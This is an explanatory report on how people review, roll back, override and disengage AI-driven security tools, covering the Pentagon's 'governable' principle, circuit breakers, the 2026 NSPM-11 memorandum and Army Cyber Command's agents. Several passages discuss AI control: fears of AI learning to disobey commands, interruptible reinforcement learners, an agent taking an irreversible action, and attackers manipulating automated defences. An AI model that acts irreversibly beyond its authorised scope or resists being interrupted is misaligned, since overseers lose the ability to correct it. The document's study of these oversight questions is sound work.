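# Governable AI in security tools: how people review, undo and override automated defensive actions

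## What makes a security tool governable

Security tools are programs that watch an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of an intruder. Antivirus software has removed suspicious files automatically for decades, but security tools now also cut computers off from the network, disable staff accounts, block traffic and change code without human approval. Some use artificial intelligence to help choose these actions. A mistake can lock a nurse out of patient records or take a shop's website offline before anyone has looked at the evidence.

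A security tool is governable when people can review, undo, override and stop its actions in time to make a difference. The US Department of Defense lists "governable" among its ethical principles for AI. As quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the principle covers the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. In everyday security work, people need more than a way to shut the tool down, because most corrections concern one action on one machine or account.

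### From alarm to action

A security tool works in four steps. First, it picks out events that look like an attack, using sensors on laptops and servers and logs of sign-ins and network traffic. Second, it decides which response, if any, fits. Third, it acts, usually by sending a command to another system, such as the directory that holds all the staff accounts. Fourth, it records what it did. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US government's guidance on handling attacks, gives high priority to recording the actions people take during an investigation and protecting those records from tampering. Automated actions need the same treatment, because people can't correct an action if there is no trace of it.

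Many automated defensive actions are forms of containment, which means limiting how far an intruder can get. NIST's examples of automated containment include quarantining malicious files and moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. The same guidance recommends that staff also be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, instead of or alongside the automated measures.

Those staff usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and responds to attacks. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), based on 444 responses, found that practically every SOC sorts incoming alerts and passes on the serious ones. The main argument for automation is the volume of alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly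 half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

SOCs write playbooks, which are predefined sequences of defensive steps, to avoid improvising. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, an OASIS industry standard for writing machine-readable playbooks, allows either a person or an automated event to start one. Software that runs playbooks can isolate the source of an attack as soon as an alert arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells executives that such automation complements human responders rather than replacing them.

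Security tools make decisions in several ways, some easier for a person to check than others. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as disabling any account that signs in from two distant countries within an hour. An analyst can read the rule, see why it fired and edit it. A trained classifier uses records of past activity to build a statistical picture of what is normal. It then scores new events by how far they depart from that picture, and the tool acts when a score passes a threshold. The analyst may see a score of 0.93 and the features that raised it, and can move the threshold or exempt an account, but there is no explicit reasoning to correct.

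The newest kind is the agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools. The definition in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) requires a large language model to make the decisions, observe the results and adapt what it does next. After an odd sign-in, for example, an agent might check the laptop's logs and then the employee's calendar before choosing a response. Older monitoring checks fixed thresholds on predefined streams of data, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026). *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between scripts that execute set patterns and agents that adjust their strategy as they work.

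An agent can use context that a fixed rule cannot, such as the fact that someone logging in from a distant country is on a business trip. But the reviewer then has to follow a chain of steps that nobody wrote in advance and that may come out differently next time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites tests in which eight language models gave inconsistent verdicts on whether code was vulnerable. Trivial renaming alone changed the answer of GPT-4, now an old model, in about one case in six.

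### One account at 3 a.m.

Suppose an employee of a British firm flies to Singapore to meet a client. At 3 a.m. British time, mid-morning in Singapore, the employee signs in from a hotel and downloads two hundred files for the meeting. The firm's security tool detects a new country, an unusual hour and a bulk download, and disables the account. That also ends the employee's open sessions and stops a nightly sales report that runs under the same account. This is a false positive, meaning that the tool has treated harmless activity as an attack. If a thief had been using a stolen password, disabling the account immediately would have been right. The firm therefore has good reason to let the tool act at night, but it also needs a way to correct the tool's mistakes.

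That begins with review, in which a person examines an action, before or after it happens, with enough information to judge it. The analyst on call opens the record, finds the three signals that led to the decision, checks the travel bookings and concludes that the employee is who they appear to be. If the record contains only "account disabled, high risk", the analyst has to guess. Restoring the account might let an intruder back in, and leaving it disabled might ruin the client meeting.

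Rollback returns the affected systems to their state before the automated action. Besides switching the account back on, this means running the sales report again and, if the tool removed the phone that the employee uses to confirm sign-ins, adding that phone back to the account. Without rollback, the analyst knows that the tool was wrong but still spends the rest of the night undoing its changes by hand.

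Override means that a person cancels, changes or forbids an action the tool has chosen. It differs from rollback, which repairs the systems but doesn't change what the tool will do next. After a rollback, the employee signs in again from the same hotel, the same three signals appear, and the tool disables the account a second time. An analyst who can only roll back has to restore the account each time this happens. An analyst who can also override the tool can exempt the account until the trip ends, or have the tool ask for an extra identity check instead of disabling it.

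To disengage a tool is to take it out of operation or remove its power to act. One wrongly disabled account hardly justifies that. But if the cause is a faulty update that makes every sign-in appear to come from abroad, the tool may disable hundreds of accounts, faster than analysts can override each decision. The analyst then needs to withdraw the tool's permission to disable accounts, preferably while leaving detection on so that the SOC still receives alarms. A firm also needs individual overrides, because with only an off switch it would have to remove everyone's protection to help one traveller.

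All four depend on someone with authority being available in time. If the only person allowed to restore accounts starts work at nine, the employee will miss the client, however good the tool's controls are. NIST notes that most incident response policies name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. A firm that automates those steps must also decide who may reverse them at night.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

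Discussions of automation usually describe people by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve each action, so in the Singapore case the tool would wait for the analyst's approval before disabling the account. A human on the loop supervises the system and can intervene while it runs, so the tool would disable the account without waiting, but the analyst could step in. A human out of the loop has no role while the system runs, so the tool would disable the account without involving the analyst.

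Ghanem places these positions on a scale of five levels of autonomy and argues that most disagreements about "human oversight" are about whether people should be in the loop or on it. The answer depends partly on how much time there is. If stolen files will be gone in five minutes and a competent analyst needs fifteen to judge the case, the analyst cannot approve each action in time. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set an authorised scope in advance, specifying the assets, times and actions within which a tool may act by itself. For the British firm, this might mean that the tool may disable only ordinary staff accounts, at any time of day, up to ten an hour, and for at most four hours each unless an analyst extends it. Any action outside the scope needs approval, and the tool may not take it if there is no time to wait for that approval.

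The labels describe where a person stands, but not whether that person can change anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to affect what the system does or the consequences; epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation; self-control, which an exhausted or distracted person may lack; and fitting intentions, such as a willingness to make the effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on this account and describes epistemic access more specifically as knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences.

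An analyst in the loop, who must approve each action, has in principle the strongest of the three positions. But at Fuchs's figure of 3,000 alerts a day, even if only one alert in ten led to a proposed action, a request for approval would arrive about every five minutes, all night, on top of the analyst's other work. The analyst may lack the knowledge to judge each request and may soon lose concentration, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. A colleague on the loop, who approves nothing but has a clear record, a working rollback and the authority to use it, may control far more. Ghanem writes that an operator without the competence, information and time that the decision needs "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". The four conditions may ask a lot of a tired analyst at 3 a.m., but the 2024 paper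 allows the required knowledge and power to vary with the context; restoring one account, for example, takes less of both than shutting down a hospital network.

It is more useful to sort oversight arrangements by what people can actually do. Under governable automation, the tool may act first, but people can review its actions, roll them back, override them and disengage the tool in time. Under full autonomy, the system chooses and carries out actions, and no person can intervene during operation. Under oversight in name only, a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. This last arrangement looks like governable automation on an organisation chart, but during an attack it works like full autonomy, and the person formally in charge can still be blamed for the result.

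Full autonomy is sometimes sensible. Ghanem would allow it for ranking alerts and removing duplicates, since these tasks change nothing on the network, provided that they can be undone quickly and automatically, an independent check exists, and attackers have little opportunity to influence the inputs.

### What can be undone

Ghanem uses five properties to decide how far to automate an action. Reversibility counts most, because it "converts an error into a cost". Security actions fall into three rough grades.

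Some automated actions can be undone. When a tool isolates a laptop, it typically blocks every connection except the one to the security console, which can then send a command to lift the block. The files stay in place. OASIS describes quarantine as a temporary measure that responders reverse once they have fixed the underlying problem. A time limit helps because nobody has to remember to lift the block. NIST suggests deciding beforehand whether a containment measure should last hours, up to two weeks or permanently. Even when a block is lifted, the laptop's owner has still lost work time. How reversible an action is also depends on more than its name. Ghanem would let a tool isolate a production machine (one that runs a live service) without approval only where automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it.

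Other actions can be undone only with further disruption. Credentials are the passwords, keys and session tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. If a tool revokes all of them across a company, the company shouldn't simply reactivate the old ones, because an intruder may have copies. Every employee has to prove their identity again and receive new credentials, and programs that sign in to other programs stop working until an engineer replaces their keys. The company gets back to work, perhaps after several days, but doesn't return to its earlier state. Automatic revocation is a realistic possibility, at least for single accounts, since Lazer and colleagues describe commercial identity systems that revoke credentials in near real time when their policies call for it.

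Some actions cannot be undone. Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives. Ghanem describes an AI agent on a software platform that did something it could not reverse, and recovery depended on a snapshot the platform had kept. Actions on someone else's network, such as disabling the server from which an attack seems to come, are final because the defender has no right to go in and repair the damage, and often had no right to be there at all. After an attack that cancelled over 800 operations in Britain, private firms could see exactly where the attackers were working from, but the Computer Misuse Act barred them from disrupting it, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* also warns that an automated defence may take a technically sound step that has effects in another country.

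An action's grade determines when a person has to review it. If an analyst can restore a laptop in a minute, reviewing the case afterwards is usually enough. A deletion can't be undone, so a person has to judge it before the tool acts. Lazer and colleagues similarly conclude from work on autonomous defence agents that irreversible actions need explicit limits on who or what may authorise them.

### How independent defensive agents were by 2026

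Most defensive systems in 2025 and 2026 still left the important decisions to people. Shahriar and colleagues sorted published research systems by how much they do without approval. Of 35 defensive systems, 5 could plan and carry out a whole task alone, 10 ran parts of a task but stopped for approval at critical points, 15 assisted a human operator and 5 only made recommendations. Of 47 offensive systems, built to find and exploit weaknesses, 39 worked alone from start to finish. The researchers attribute the gap more to caution than to lack of ability, since quarantining computers or cutting connections can badly disrupt the organisation being protected. They report that 85.7% of defensive systems have an "approval gate", but that figure includes every system that could not complete a whole task alone, even those that only advise and so have nothing to approve. It also describes research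 prototypes, not products in use.

Evidence of how these tools are used in practice comes from surveys of practitioners. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) comes from a company that sells AI security products and so has an interest in the subject, but its figures are modest. Answers also differ by role. Chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security, report twice as much independent action by the tools as do the analysts who work with them.

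| What AI may do in the respondent's SOC | All respondents | Chief information security officers | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Recommend only | 13% | 5% | 27% |

Darktrace reads the difference as overconfidence at the top, which is plausible, although the two groups may also work for different kinds of organisation.

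Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, found even less independence. Among practitioners whose organisations use AI for security, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, which the questionnaire defined as operating "with very little oversight", while 39% said they used AI for automated incident response. Only 37% were confident in AI decisions on incident response without human involvement, and about two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. A review of research on alert handling, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

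These surveys mostly measure whether a tool needs human approval before it acts. A tool among Darktrace's 14% could still be governable if an analyst can reverse its actions within minutes, while oversight of one among the 70% could exist in name only if the analyst approves everything. Crowley's results give some reason to worry about such nominal oversight. While 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow, and elsewhere it may be unclear who is supposed to check the output. Organisations also know rather little about their false alarms. In Bromiley's survey, 41% followed whether false alarms were falling, but only 17% formally tracked the false-positive rate, which the British firm would need to estimate how often to expect a repeat of the Singapore incident.

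## The Pentagon's "governable" principle from 2019 to 2026

The word "governable" came into American defence policy through the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Department of Defense's leaders. In July 2018 the department asked the Board to propose ethical principles for AI. The Board held public sessions at two universities, consulted more than 100 experts and tested its draft in a tabletop exercise. Its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, recommended that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board intended the principles for both combat and non-combat systems, so they apply to software that guards a payroll server as well as to a drone. NATO adopted a similar principle of governability in 2021.

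### From the draft to the adopted text

The Secretary of Defense adopted an amended version of the five principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the final wording. Three of the changes concern "governable", and two others affect how well people can supervise a system.

| Point | Board's draft, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
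|---|---|---|
| Governable: what the system must detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: who or what disengages it | "human or automated" | no mention |
| Governable: what justifies disengaging it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |
| Responsible: what people answer for | development, deployment, use and outcomes | development, deployment and use |
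| Traceable: who must understand the system | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |

Escalation means that each side's response provokes a stronger one from the other. Deleting "escalatory" did not narrow the principle, because "or other" already covered every kind of unintended behaviour. But an engineer who reads only the 2020 text won't learn which danger the Board had most in mind.

Replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" makes the duty wider and harder to test. An engineer can test for disruption, such as by checking whether a server still responds, but can't test for every unintended consequence. The Board had explained in a footnote that "harm" could include harm to the department's own infrastructure, communications or ability to conduct operations. That would cover a security tool that cuts off a server the department needs.

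The removal of "human or automated" matters less than it seems, even if it looks like the biggest change. The "or" in the draft already allowed a design in which only software could stop the system, and the adopted text allows this too, so neither version guarantees that a person can stop it.

The other two changes have opposing effects. The department dropped "outcomes" from the list of what its personnel remain responsible for, which makes it easier to argue that an operator who used a tool correctly isn't responsible for what it did. But "relevant personnel" can include a night-shift analyst, who is rarely an expert in machine learning but has to judge whether the tool was right.

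### Circuit breakers for cyber systems

The Defense Innovation Board's most concrete advice on cyber systems comes under "responsible" rather than "governable". In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Board worried that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could find an "off-ramp", a political or diplomatic way out of a crisis. It thought that digital systems were more prone to this than some physical ones, and that growing reliance on machine learning in cybersecurity added to the risk, especially in offensive operations and "hack-backs", in which a defender breaks into the attacker's computers.

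The Board's model was the stock market, where American regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices hit preset thresholds. The pause gives people time to find out whether prices are falling because of real news or because trading programs are reacting to one another. For the Pentagon, the Board suggested limiting the types or amounts of force a system may use, decoupling AI cyber systems from one another, and using layered authorisations. It offered these as options and did not work out designs, but it is fairly easy to see how they would apply to a defensive tool.

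If a tool normally isolates four or five computers a day on a military network, an engineer could set a breaker at 30 in an hour. Once the tool reaches that number, it keeps detecting attacks but stops isolating machines until a person has reviewed the case and reset the breaker. This is stricter than the hourly limit that the British firm in the Singapore example might set, where the tool resumes by itself when the hour is up. A breaker is useful when the tool itself may have gone wrong.

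A circuit breaker can also stop the tool when the defender wants it to continue, because a fast-spreading infection produces the same burst of isolations as a faulty update. An attacker who learns the threshold could trigger 30 false alarms to trip the breaker, then begin the real attack. A circuit breaker therefore only works if someone is available to reset it.

Decoupling is meant to keep automated tools from setting each other off. Suppose one tool isolates any server that sends an unusual amount of traffic, and a second tool moves an unreachable server's work to a backup. The backup now sends an unusual amount of traffic, so the first tool isolates that too. The service goes down even though both tools worked as designed. If the second tool has to wait for a person's approval before acting on the first tool's decisions, the chain stops after one step, but the response to a real attack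 also slows down.

With layered authorisations, larger actions need approval from higher up. The tool might isolate a laptop on its own, but need a shift leader's approval to isolate a server and a commander's approval to cut off a whole base. This fits how armed forces already delegate authority, but the most damaging actions, which may also be the most urgent, have to wait for approval from the busiest people.

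The Board did not discuss a limit of the comparison with a stock exchange. A regulator can halt trading for both buyers and sellers, but a military defender can pause only its own tools, so the intruder keeps working.

### What an engineer has to build

The adopted principle requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to make it possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

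The first job, detecting unintended behaviour, requires a written account of what the system is for. The Board wanted designers and users to have a catalogue of possible failures and the likely scale of harm from each. Its examples of causes include manipulation by an adversary, influences that the designers left out of their model, a system's ability to modify itself, and breakdowns between people and machines. For a security tool, an entry might describe an intruder who plants false evidence so that the tool disables the account of the administrator trying to stop the attack.

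The system must then detect when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for. The Board proposed that it should then either ask a human operator for guidance or halt, with a looser requirement for low-risk uses in mature fields. Halting is a reasonable default for a delivery robot, but a security tool that halts leaves the network with less protection. The engineer therefore has to decide, for each kind of action, whether doing nothing is safer than risking a wrong action.

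For the second job, the Board recommended designs that people can interrupt safely, and complex systems whose parts can fail without bringing down the rest. Interruption is hard with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, because repeated interruptions become part of the system's experience and can distort what it learns. The Board pointed to a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that such systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions.

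The Board considered requiring a complete off switch for every AI system but decided against it. It reasoned that the department may already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could limit what the department can do. It conceded that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable". The argument has some merit for munitions in flight but much less for security software, which runs on the department's own computers and which an administrator can normally stop.

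Stopping the software does not undo its earlier actions, however, and the principle does not mention rollback. If a tool wrongly disables 400 accounts, those accounts stay disabled after an operator deactivates it. The principle also sets no time limit, so a shutdown procedure that takes six hours would meet the wording. It does not cover overriding a single action while the tool keeps running, and it does not specify who can deactivate the tool.

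Two of the other principles fill part of the gap. Under "traceable", the Board suggested reviewing systems after they have been in use and logging who used them and for what purpose. An analyst needs such logs to review an action. Under "responsible", it argued that commanders and operators need proper training and appropriate information about a system's behaviour before anyone can hold them responsible. This requirement is close to the "epistemic access" that the 2024 paper on effective oversight requires of an overseer. But none of the five principles covers returning a network to its earlier state.

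It would be unfair to expect all this from a single sentence that applies to everything from personnel software to missiles. The Board wrote that reasonable measures would vary with the system and its use. The omissions matter if no more detailed rule fills them, and the obvious candidate does not fill them for cyber tools.

### A weapons rule that leaves out cyberspace

That candidate is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action, including those a person supervises and can override. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2016, American diplomats defended the vague word "appropriate" by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon, its surroundings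 and the risks of the mission.

The directive is more specific than the governable principle on several points. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

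The directive exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so none of this applies to cyber tools. Most defensive software would fall outside it even without that exemption. The Board noted that the directive does not cover AI unrelated to weapon systems, and a tool that isolates one of the department's own laptops is not a weapon. The Board gave the example of the Sea Hunter, a Navy vessel that hunts submarines by itself but needs no senior review under the directive because it carries no weapons.

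The exemption is defensible for everyday security work. Officials could not sensibly review a program that quarantines suspicious files as they would a missile, especially when its detection rules may change every week. The law of war and the ordinary chain of command still apply to whatever the tool does. But the exemption depends on the kind of technology, not on how much damage an action can do. A defensive agent that cuts off a medical or supply network during a conflict could endanger lives without firing anything, and the directive's time limits and operator controls would not apply to it. For such an agent, the department's general statement on disengagement is still the one sentence from 2020. Neither document specifies how the Army and Cyber Command control the agents on their networks in practice.

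### Two documents from 2026

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the strategy as emphasizing a "wartime footing", with the department becoming an "AI first" fighting force. The strategy sets new timelines for AI development and calls for measuring how new AI affects military missions.

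The strategy also changes what "responsible AI" means in practice. Since 2021 the department had used the term for its programme to put the five principles into effect. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that responsible AI is to use models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may and may not do with its product. The new meaning therefore concerns limits that suppliers place on the department, rather than limits the department places on its own systems. GAO still describes responsible AI as the way the department implements the 2020 principles, so both meanings are in use and the new one has not formally replaced the old.

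President Donald Trump signed the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

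On paper, this definition suits security work better than the 2020 governable principle, whose only remedy is to disengage or deactivate the system. "Corrective action" can also include restoring one account or forbidding one kind of response, and monitoring outcomes means looking at what happened to the network as well as whether the software is running. The definition thus uses the word "outcomes", which the department removed from its responsible principle in 2020. It still contains no deadline, and "as needed" leaves open who decides that something needs correcting.

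The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from technical malfunctions. The wording covers the recovery of AI systems that have degraded or lost data, and doesn't obviously extend to repairing a network that a working AI system has disrupted. The term appears only in the published text's list of definitions.

The president ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update to the disputed definitions. The department does not seem to have published a new version by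 early December, so it remains unclear whether it will keep the exemption for cyberspace.

Another order in the memorandum may matter more for defensive tools. It gave two government bodies the same 90 days to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which include many military and intelligence networks. That policy could set the rules on review and rollback that the weapons directive lacks. A classified annex was also due, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

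### Who holds the off switch

The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no commercial company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

There is a good security argument for this, because an intruder who gains control of any remote off switch can turn off the defences before attacking. A supplier might also use its own switch during a political or commercial dispute. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations allowed "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The January strategy had already dealt with a supplier's power to restrict use through contract terms, and the June memorandum extends this to restrictions made through the software itself.

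The rule is awkward to apply to security products because their makers constantly send out new detection rules and withdraw faulty ones, often through a remote service they run. Suppose a bad update causes a tool to isolate healthy servers at a base in the middle of the night. The maker may well notice first, because it sees the same fault in other customers' systems. If the company can stop the tool remotely, the base recovers sooner, but the company has the power that the memorandum forbids.

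The sentence is also ambiguous. The phrase about the government's knowledge and approval may apply only to modifying a system, in which case a supplier could not keep a remote shutdown even with the department's consent. If it applies to the whole list, the department could agree in advance to let the supplier stop a runaway tool. Contract lawyers will presumably have to choose between the two readings, and their choice could affect how many servers the base loses to such a tool.

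Taking the switch away from the supplier leaves open who should control it. The candidates include the operator who watches the tool, the commander whose mission depends on the network, the team that runs the network and an automatic circuit breaker. The operator can see that the tool is misbehaving, but may not know that one of the isolated servers supports a current operation. The commander knows about the operation, but probably can't tell a malfunction from an attack. If the operator has to get the commander's approval before stopping anything, the tool may isolate every server first.

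A workable arrangement would probably let the operator stop new actions immediately and leave the decision about restoring systems to someone who knows the mission. Pausing a tool is quick and easy to reverse, so it needs less authority than reopening connections that an intruder might use. The 2020 principle and the 2026 memorandum allow the department to work this way but don't require it.

If only the government may use a switch, the government also needs staff who understand the product well enough to use it. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the review, the Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An operator who cannot tell why a tool is isolating servers can still stop it, but will find it hard to judge whether they should.

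### Obstacles removed or safeguards weakened

Supporters and critics draw opposite conclusions from the changes of 2026. The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the armed forces down without making them safer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the June memorandum, promises advanced and reliable systems for the armed forces "while ensuring their responsible use". The memorandum itself gives this reading some support, since it requires controllability, prioritizes research on it, and orders common methods for testing AI systems. A commander who gets a useful tool with a working control panel two years earlier is arguably better off than one still waiting for approval.

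Critics see the assurances as empty. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) more neutrally describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

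Critics can also point to the memorandum's enforcement provisions. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. The memorandum sets no comparable penalty for an agency that deploys an uncontrollable system. It keeps commanders accountable, but the relevant passage covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties and does not mention malfunctions.

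The June definition of control is stronger than the one before it, so the wording alone cannot settle the dispute. Whether the department has people to turn the words into working controls matters more, and on this GAO's findings support the critics. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI contains 64 lines of effort, meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of them were incomplete as of April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

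The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. Bot Mutiny adds that during the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. In August 2025, the department also moved its chief AI office down a level, from reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary to sitting under the official in charge of research and engineering.

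The 2026 policies did not cause all of this. The council stopped meeting more than a year before the January strategy, and some of the unfinished work may date back to 2022. The new policies have increased the pressure to adopt AI quickly in a department that was already behind on developing ways to control it.

GAO also looked at one use of AI in each of ten organisations, including Cyber Command. According to Bot Mutiny, nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The Marine Corps reported that the tools for responsible AI were not available on its classified systems. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) concludes more broadly that some AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines. GAO did not choose the ten cases to represent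 all 378, so they do not show how common these problems are.

The examples involving agentic AI are the closest to governable security tools. But the published figures count only committees, posts and plans. They do not show in how many of the 378 cases an operator can stop the system, how long that takes, or whether anyone has tested it. Even where guidance provides for an oversight body, no one may be on duty when a tool starts isolating servers.

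Owen Daniels of CSET sees no need to choose between speed and safeguards. He told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because operators learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do. On that view, the empty posts are a military weakness as well as an ethical one. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. But its officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

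## Army and Cyber Command agents on military networks

US Cyber Command runs the American military's cyberspace operations, and Army Cyber Command is the Army's part of it. Both defend the department's networks and attack adversaries' networks. By August 2026, Army Cyber Command had AI agents searching the department's network for intruders every day, so its officers had to decide questions that the "governable" principle leaves open, such as who watches an agent and when it needs permission to act.

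### A half-day exercise at the Pentagon

On 27 April 2026 the Army held a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined crisis without touching real systems. Senior executives from 14 technology companies took part. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names 12 of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the security firms CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Darktrace; the other two asked to stay anonymous. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent policy group, designed the exercise.

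The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a scenario set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary uses AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapt to the Army's defences faster than people can respond. The industry executives in the exercise had to propose agents that would improve those defences and find ways around the weaknesses of a network that mixes old and new equipment.

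Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a half-day seminar in which each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. Nobody simulated the attacks move by move. This format can gather ideas and find gaps in policy, but because no agent ran, it can't show whether an agent would have stopped the attacks or how many healthy computers it would have cut off. The seminar also isn't evidence that attackers outpace human defenders, since the organisers wrote that into the scenario. Several of the executives' companies sell automated defences, so they had an obvious interest in the outcome.

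Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points, none of them a product, and said that much of the work concerned people and organisation. The Army also planned to test promising tools in pilots of 30 to 90 days.

### The risk continuum

The most important item on Eubank's list was what he called a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much risk the Army will accept from agents in different circumstances. Speaking to reporters, Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation. He suggested that the Army might accept a different level of risk during a wartime wave of attacks than in peacetime.

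An agent's authorised scope can widen as the danger grows. Suppose an agent finds signs of an intruder on a server that schedules supply flights. In peacetime, it might have to wait ten minutes for an officer's approval before isolating the server. In a war, with hundreds of alerts arriving at once, the Army might let it isolate the server immediately and have the officer review the case afterwards.

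The idea is reasonable, but war makes both mistakes and delays more harmful. Wrongly isolating the server holds up some deliveries in peacetime, but in a war it might leave a unit without ammunition. A continuum that depended only on the level of threat would give agents the most freedom when their errors do the most harm. It would work better if it also depended on the action, so that in war the agent gained freedom to isolate laptops, which an operator can quickly reconnect, but not to shut down the supply system.

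The Army would also need a person with the authority to decide when to move along the continuum, and a rule for moving back. An adversary who knows that a flood of alerts gives the agents more freedom could send many harmless probes to trigger that change, then trick the agents into isolating the wrong machines. After the exercise, Eubank told his staff to work out what the continuum should look like. The Army does not appear to have published the result.

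### Agents with job descriptions

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in the same month as the exercise. About ten soldiers and civilians build the command's agents, train them and help other staff use them. Eubank revealed the group in August. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimic human workflows.

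Each agent has a work role modelled on a human job. A host analyst, for example, examines individual computers for traces of an intruder, and a data engineer prepares the data that other analysts need. Some agents work as a red team, which attacks the Army's own systems to find their weaknesses. Eubank said the command has 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the department's network every day, along with elements of its cyber protection teams. He did not say how many agents make up an element. By October the task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents.

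Eubank has said publicly that he and his staff meet every day to set limits on what the agents may do. For each risk, they ask whether a person should be responsible for it or whether an agent could be.

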